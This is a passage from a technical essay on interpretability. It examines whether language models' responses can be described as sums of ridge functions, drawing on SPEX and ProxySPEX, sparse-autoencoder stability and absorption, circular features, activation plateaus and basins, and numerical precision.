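Researchers have hidden parts of a language model's input and observed how the output changes, to measure how far the model departs from a sum of separate effects. For example, in the review "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores each word separately gives positive scores to "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

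Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed a method for finding such interactions in long inputs. It divides a text into n words or sentences and replaces some of them with a placeholder token. A list m of zeros and ones records which parts are hidden. The output is a single number, such as the logit for "positive review". There are 2ⁿ possible lists, and any function of them has an exact expansion

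f(m) = the sum of F(S)·(−1)^(number of ones among the parts in S),

over all sets S of parts. The coefficient F(S) measures the interaction among the parts in S. This is the Fourier transform for strings of bits, the same one that the Goldreich–Levin algorithm searches.

With 1,000 words there are about 10³⁰¹ coefficients, but SPEX relies on only a few being large. It works in three steps:

1. It sorts all the coefficients at random into 256 groups and finds the total for each group from a set of queries. It does this three times with different groupings, so most large coefficients should be alone in some group.
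2. It repeats the queries with certain parts of the list m flipped. Each flip changes the signs of some coefficients in a known pattern, and the resulting signs reveal which set S is responsible. An error-correcting code makes this reliable for sets of up to about five parts.
3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and looks for others that were masked by them.

SPEX takes roughly 38,000 queries for an input of 1,000 words. Kang and colleagues tested it with DistilBERT on 160 film reviews, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 questions about sets of Wikipedia articles and 100 questions that require reasoning about a paragraph. They measured how well each method predicted the model's output when parts of the input were hidden, using 10,000 random choices of which parts to hide. On long inputs, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that score each part separately.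 Most of the interactions it found involved fewer than five parts.

In one example, GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. It was wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

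With *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about a tenth as many queries for equally accurate explanations. They noticed that interactions are often hierarchical, so if three parts interact strongly, pairs of them usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, they took the sets of parts with the largest coefficients and removed one part at a time from each set. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. ProxySPEX therefore fits decision trees, which learn hierarchical patterns easily, to the model's outputs and then extracts the coefficients from the trees.

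The ProxySPEX paper compares its method with a linear fit on four datasets, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. Because each part of the input is either hidden or visible, a linear fit can represent any sum of the parts' separate effects. The linear fit's accuracy stopped improving as the number of queries grew, while ProxySPEX's kept rising. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate. So the models' outputs are not just sums of the separate effects of words or sentences.

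The outputs can still be sums of ridge functions. The AND neuron from earlier, ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − 1), is a ridge function, and it makes the first two parts interact. Each term in the expansion is also a ridge function at these points, since (−1)^(m₁ + m₂) equals cos(π(m₁ + m₂)). Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to describe a model's response to hiding parts of one input. In this limited sense, a language model can be close to a sum of a few hundred ridge functions.

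However, these experiments can't identify response directions. Since m₁ and m₂ are always 0 or 1, cos(π(m₁ + m₂)) and cos(π(m₁ − m₂)) are always equal, although their directions are perpendicular. The experiments can identify which parts interact, but identifying the direction would require testing values between 0 and 1, which no query does. Each set of coefficients also describes only one text.

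The SPEX fits can be accurate enough to find the important words, but they are much less accurate than Liu's theorem requires. When Butler and colleagues measured the hierarchy, they ran SPEX until it explained more than 90% of the variance in the outputs. At exactly 90%, the typical error is about 32% of the outputs' standard deviation.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX inside a model, by switching attention heads on and off in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered exam questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. They could also remove more heads by accounting for interactions than by using the linear fit. The heads' effects therefore don't simply add up, although switching a head on or off doesn't show how the output would change for activations in between.

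## Separation, response shape and noise in trained networks

Even if part of a trained network were close to a sum of one-directional responses, Liu's theorem would apply only if the directions were well separated and the outputs matched the sum almost exactly at every point. Most evidence about separation in large models comes from sparse autoencoders, which find candidate feature directions. These may differ from response directions, and the autoencoders don't find the same ones every time.

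### Directions that depend on the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each learned 32,768 candidate features, called *latents*. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

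Paulo and Belrose then paired up the latents of the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with an inner product of at least 0.7 between the unit-length directions. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared for autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

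An inner product of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so even shared latents may not be closely aligned. But the matches aren't due to chance, because two random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.04.

With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. The share with a match was lower in wider autoencoders, and longer training raised it. It was also higher in an older design that penalizes the total activity of the latents. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of the latents in a much smaller autoencoder had a match in a second run, although that test compared only decoder directions.

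The network may still have definite directions despite this disagreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training, which can reach many different solutions. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run probably misses real features. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents tend to lie in subspaces that recur across runs, although the individual directions within them don't. These latents may be arbitrary axes for a subspace that the network really uses.

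Any estimate of γ from an autoencoder is especially fragile, because γ is the minimum over all pairs of directions. With 131,000 latents there are about 8.6 billion pairs, and one spurious pair is enough to make the estimate tiny.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger autoencoder often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects it in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, by predicting a word's first letter from a few latents. Adding a second latent hardly improves the prediction for N but improves it sharply for L, which suggests that the two latents divide the L words between them. If a network responded separately along many such closely related directions, γ could be very small.

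But splitting can also come from the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction with little total activity. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. The data had only two features, but a random set of 1,000 directions scored better on this objective than the best set of two. Shi and colleagues also report that Braun and colleagues found an autoencoder with 593 latents for a single direction, and that this direction had no effect on the model's behavior after the first position in a text. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used only two latents for it.

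*Absorption* occurs when a general latent fails to activate because a more specific latent already represents its feature. Suppose a network stores "starts with S" along w₁ and "is the word *short*" along a perpendicular direction w₂. The activation for "short" is then w₁ + w₂. An autoencoder with the true directions needs two active latents to reconstruct it. If the latent for "short" uses the decoder direction w₁ + w₂ instead, the S latent can stay inactive on this word, and the reconstruction is still perfect with lower total activity.

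The network's two directions are perpendicular, with a γ of 1, but the autoencoder's decoder directions are only 45 degrees apart. If "short" contributed a tenth as much to the activation as "starts with S", the decoder directions would be 6 degrees apart, and γ would appear to be 0.1.

Shi and colleagues report a case like this in Gemma 2 2B, where the latent for words beginning with S does not activate on "short". Removing the latent for "short" lowered the score of the correct letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. Removing any other latent changed this score by less than 0.5. Across autoencoders, the average rate of absorption reached about 35%, and *A is for Absorption* finds that this rate rises with width and sparsity.

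An autoencoder's latents, whether near-parallel or well separated, are weak evidence about whether a network satisfies Liu's separation assumption. Latents can be well separated even when the network's features are not, because an autoencoder with too few latents tends to merge correlated features into one.

### Families of correlated features

The word-storing networks of Prieto and colleagues give cleaner evidence, because their true features are known. When a network had 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, the words' directions formed clusters by meaning. With 800 dimensions the clusters faded, but they returned when training included weight decay. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 10,000 if each word has its own direction of length one, but can be as low as the number of dimensions if the network reconstructs words from components that related words share. Language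 models are usually trained with weight decay too, so their related features seem likely to have small angles between them.

If k lines are spread evenly over a half-turn in a plane, γ = sin(π/k). This is 0.31 for ten lines, 0.031 for a hundred and 0.0031 for a thousand. The complexity of Liu's algorithm is polynomial in 1/γ, but the exponent matters a lot. In the strictest window-width condition quoted earlier from the proof, halving γ multiplies the required width by about 34 million.

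A further problem is that directions spread over a full circle can be opposite, and opposite directions lie on the same line. If the twelve months pointed in evenly spaced directions in a plane, January would be opposite July, and the other months would pair up the same way. The months would occupy only six lines, so Liu's algorithm could return at most six directions. The seven days of the week would stay distinct, with a γ of 0.43, because no two of seven evenly spaced directions are opposite.

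However, a circle in a plot may not be a circle in the activation space. In Prieto and colleagues' network, the months form a circle when projected onto two dimensions. But a linear decoder trained to recover all twelve month features explained 98% of their variance. This would be impossible if the directions all lay in one plane, because a linear decoder can't recover which of twelve words occur in a passage from only two numbers.

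For example, suppose each month's direction has two parts of equal length, one on the circle and one in a dimension no other month uses. The two-dimensional plot still shows a perfect circle, but the lines are all at least 60 degrees apart and γ is 0.87. So the separation of a family depends on dimensions that the usual plots leave out. If the directions did all lie in a plane, the Hessian method would fail and Liu's algorithm would still work, as with the three neurons earlier.

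A continuous family contains lines at arbitrarily small angles to each other, so it has no positive γ. A finite set of lines can approximate it. For example, ten lines matched the distance from a center to within 0.7%. But a 0.7% error grows in proportion to the distance, so over an unlimited range it exceeds any fixed ε.

### Circles, maps and curves

Liu's theorem also requires each response to depend on a single projection. Circular features may break this assumption if later layers use the position on the circle rather than each coordinate separately.

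The main evidence, summarized by Shi and colleagues, comes from Engels and colleagues, who found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 Small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced the part of an activation that lay in the circle's plane with the corresponding part from another prompt. This had most of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activation.

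The plane therefore contains information that the later layers can use, but the experiment doesn't show how they use it. They could respond to the angle or separately to several directions in the plane. GPT-2 Small also has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 prompts about days and 10 of 144 about months correctly, so a model can have a circle and still be bad at the tasks the circle would help with.

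Prieto and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some circles. Their network had twelve one-dimensional features, one for each month's name, and arranged them in a circle because neighboring months often occur in the same passages. A circle of months in a language model could arise the same way, without any circular variable for later layers to use.

This explanation doesn't cover every circle. Networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, develop circles even when no two numbers are correlated in the data. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to *value-coding features*, quantities such as the sine and cosine of an angle that we can read from the activation with an inner product. *Presence-coding features* indicate whether something, such as a particular word, is present.

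They also trained a network to predict the direction of one US city from another, for example that Seattle is northwest of Denver. Its representations of the cities contained a map. Keeping just the map's two coordinates reduced accuracy only from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give.

This example shows that a two-dimensional representation doesn't require a two-dimensional response. To tell whether Seattle is north of Denver, the network only needs the difference between their latitudes, which is a single projection of the two cities' combined representations. One hidden layer of ReLUs follows the representations, so the network's output scores are exact sums of ridge functions. Whether two cities are within 100 miles of each other would be harder to compute this way, because it depends on both coordinates together.

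Curves can work similarly. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. The neuron ReLU(v·x − 0.9) responds only to activations within about 26 degrees of v, so it detects one section of the circle although it has only one response direction. A network could cover the whole circle with such neurons, but narrower sections would require more neurons, with smaller angles between them.

Autoencoders describe curves in much the same way. Shi and colleagues cite a report by Gurnee and colleagues that, in a counting task, a model represents a character count along a curve, which the latents divide into sections. Bhalla and colleagues found that adding latents kept increasing the share of a curve's variance they explained, long after they outnumbered the dimensions the curve needed. For a curve representing years, most autoencoders learned some latents for the decade and others for the final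 digit.

The number of latents on a curve may therefore reflect the autoencoder's size more than the number of directions the network responds to. Individual latents are even harder to interpret because they vary with the training seed. Bhalla and colleagues found that latent directions aligned poorly overall but better within a single curve, so the curve seems more reliable than any one direction along it.

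### Plateaus and the rest of the activation

Instead of using autoencoders, researchers can change an activation directly and measure how the later layers respond. When they move it gradually from one text's activation to another's, the output often changes very little for most of the way and then changes abruptly. *Activation plateaus* points out that this raises questions about how networks represent continuous features.

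*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) finds that such a path typically crosses only one important boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of neurons switch on or off along it. A complete list of neuron creases would therefore be too detailed to explain the one change that matters. The stable regions don't exist in untrained models, and their boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. Sharper boundaries imply steeper responses, which raise the Lipschitz constant L and therefore the resources Liu's algorithm needs.

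A plateau is consistent with the theorem's assumptions, since a ReLU with a positive threshold has one. The plateau's length can also depend on the rest of the activation, as it does for the sum of the pentagon decoder's five estimates, each of which is a ridge function. If the activation h starts at the origin and moves along w₀, the sum stays at zero until h has moved 0.309. If h starts at w₁ and moves in the same direction, the sum rises immediately, because w₁ already extends 0.309 in the direction w₀.

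*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with a sum of a few ridge functions. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers move an activation around a circle centered at the origin, pass each point through several layers, and measure how fast the output moves. Where it moves slowly, the layers bring nearby activations closer together. They call such a region a *basin*.

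They mapped the basins around English, Chinese and Greek activations in Llama. English has the largest basin, and the boundaries between the three form a T. The boundary between two of the basins stops where it meets the third, whereas a ridge function's steep band, like the crease of a ReLU, would continue in a straight line. This is only suggestive, because many ridge functions together could still approximate a T and the evidence consists of a few heat maps.

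The same experiments show that random queries can be misleading. Finlayson and colleagues created synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Two real activations usually have a boundary between them, while two synthetic ones usually share a basin. If we pick one pair of each kind at random, the real pair has the higher boundary 94% to over 99% of the time, depending on the model. Liu's algorithm draws its queries from a Gaussian, so many of the directions it found might describe how the network handles activations that never occur.

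Finlayson and colleagues used circles because straight lines had caused problems. In models that normalize each layer's input, very large activations x came out as approximately x + c, where c is constant. This directly supports the earlier argument that distant queries reveal little about such layers.

They also tested how much the effect of one direction varies between activations. They added a fixed vector to English activations to make Llama continue in Chinese. With the best single strength, the model produced a non-Chinese token 11.2% of the time. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the middle of the next basin, reduced this to 10.6%. The best possible choice for each activation gave 4.4%. So the right strength varies considerably, but the basins explain only a small part of the variation. The basins explained more of it on text from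 outside Wikipedia, where the three rates were 8.2%, 6.6% and 3.9%.

### Evidence for special directions

Liu's theorem is useful only if the later layers respond nonlinearly along particular directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by perturbing activations along candidate feature directions obtained from pairs of contrasting prompts. The model was less robust to these perturbations than to perturbations along mixtures of two such directions.

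They measured the difference by assigning each perturbation an effective size. If it has components a and b along two feature directions, its size is

(|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With perpendicular directions and p = 2, the effective size is the ordinary length, so a mixture has the same size as a pure perturbation of equal length. The function x₁² + x₂² is similarly ambiguous because it has no preferred axes. With p = 4, an equal mixture of length 1 has an effective size of 0.84, so the feature directions stand out. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that values of p above 2 described the models better. In a toy model with known features, p was also above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the candidate directions away from them.

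This is some of the best evidence that trained networks have the kind of nonlinearity that makes directions identifiable. It doesn't show that their responses add up like ridge functions. Earlier work also gives a reason for caution. *Interim research report*, an early study of plateaus in GPT-2, found that moving towards another real activation affected the output more than moving in a random direction. According to a later note on the report, much of this difference may have come from an unsuitable baseline.

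Adding up an autoencoder's latent directions doesn't fully reproduce the network's response to a real activation either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations from latents and finds that they lack the plateaus that surround real ones. The artificial activations may combine latents in unnatural ways, or the latents may leave out something that the later layers need. Since different seeds give different latents, we can't determine which explanation is right from a failure with one autoencoder.

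### Smooth responses and rounded numbers

Fornasier and colleagues' Hessian method fails for ReLUs, but Liu's algorithm works for them. Many language models instead use smooth functions that resemble the ReLU, such as the GELU and the SiLU. The GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and the SiLU is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both have three bounded derivatives, which is one of the conditions for the Hessian method.

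Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation makes little difference to Liu's guarantee. The GELU never differs from the ReLU by more than 0.17, so over a wide interval a straight line fits both about equally badly. The slopes of the GELU and the SiLU stay below 1.13, so the Lipschitz condition isn't a problem for a single neuron. In current models, though, the SiLU often appears inside a gated unit, which isn't a ridge function.

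Derivative methods also need precise outputs. Many models run in *bfloat16*, a number format with only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. The curvature of a GELU is at most 0.8. If we estimate it from outputs near 1 at three points spaced 0.1 apart, rounding errors of 0.004 could change the estimate by 1.6, twice the maximum curvature. With double precision and a spacing of 0.001, the rounding error in the estimate would be below a billionth.

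The order of operations can also change the result. In bfloat16, the numbers just above 256 are two apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. When a server processes several requests together, the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers, so the same query may return slightly different outputs each time. Hardware usually keeps running totals in a more precise format, which reduces this effect.

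Someone who has the weights can remove most of this noise by fixing the order of operations and using more digits. Because the weights are definite numbers, software could calculate the output to a hundred digits, although very slowly. That is precise enough even for the errors of about 10⁻³⁴ in the earlier reading of Liu's proof. A user who queries a model through a public interface can't do this, and repeating a query doesn't help much because rounding that is the same every time doesn't average out.

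### The part that no sum explains

Greater numerical precision can't remove the error that arises when a network isn't a sum of ridge functions. Liu's limit ε covers this error as well as numerical error, even on very rare queries. Suppose a network exactly equals a sum of ridge functions except on one query in a million, where it is off by 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.000001, but ε is 1.

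The closest available figures for language models describe how much sparse autoencoders leave out on average. Shi and colleagues report that three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. They also give a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, where the unexplained fraction is

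0.186 + 2.708·m^−0.317

for an autoencoder with m latents. With 131,000 latents it is about 25%, and with a million about 22%. If the trend continued, even an unlimited number of latents would leave 18.6% unexplained, although this figure is an extrapolation. At 25%, the typical error is half the activation's standard deviation. As a proportion, this is more than a hundred times the largest rounding error in bfloat16.

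Seed instability matters less for this comparison because the unexplained fraction doesn't depend on matching individual latents between runs. The larger problem is that the unexplained fraction measures errors in activations, while Liu's ε limits errors in the output. Most of what an autoencoder leaves out might have little effect on the output, or a small part of it might have a large effect.

In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also describe, a small part of the variance in a model's representations affected its answers much more than the rest did. For each word, the researchers found the direction in the activation that most directly affected the model's chance of outputting that word. Combinations of a few of these directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the model's representations of concepts. Exchanging this part between two concepts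 put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers exchanged everything else.

*Transcoders* are closer to Liu's setting. A transcoder predicts a feedforward layer's output from its input, using a wide set of units that usually each respond to one direction. According to Shi and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feedforward layers of an 18-layer model with transcoders, added correction terms for what the transcoders missed, and traced the paths of influence from input to output. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 63% of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through at least one correction term. This fell to 39% when each unit could also contribute to later layers. These results show that one-directional units still leave out a lot of the computation, though the percentages describe paths rather than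 errors and so can't be compared with ε.

The errors are also systematic, so they would not average out over many queries. Engels and colleagues could predict 70–95% of the variation in the size of an autoencoder's error from the activation, and larger autoencoders tended to fail on the same texts as smaller ones.
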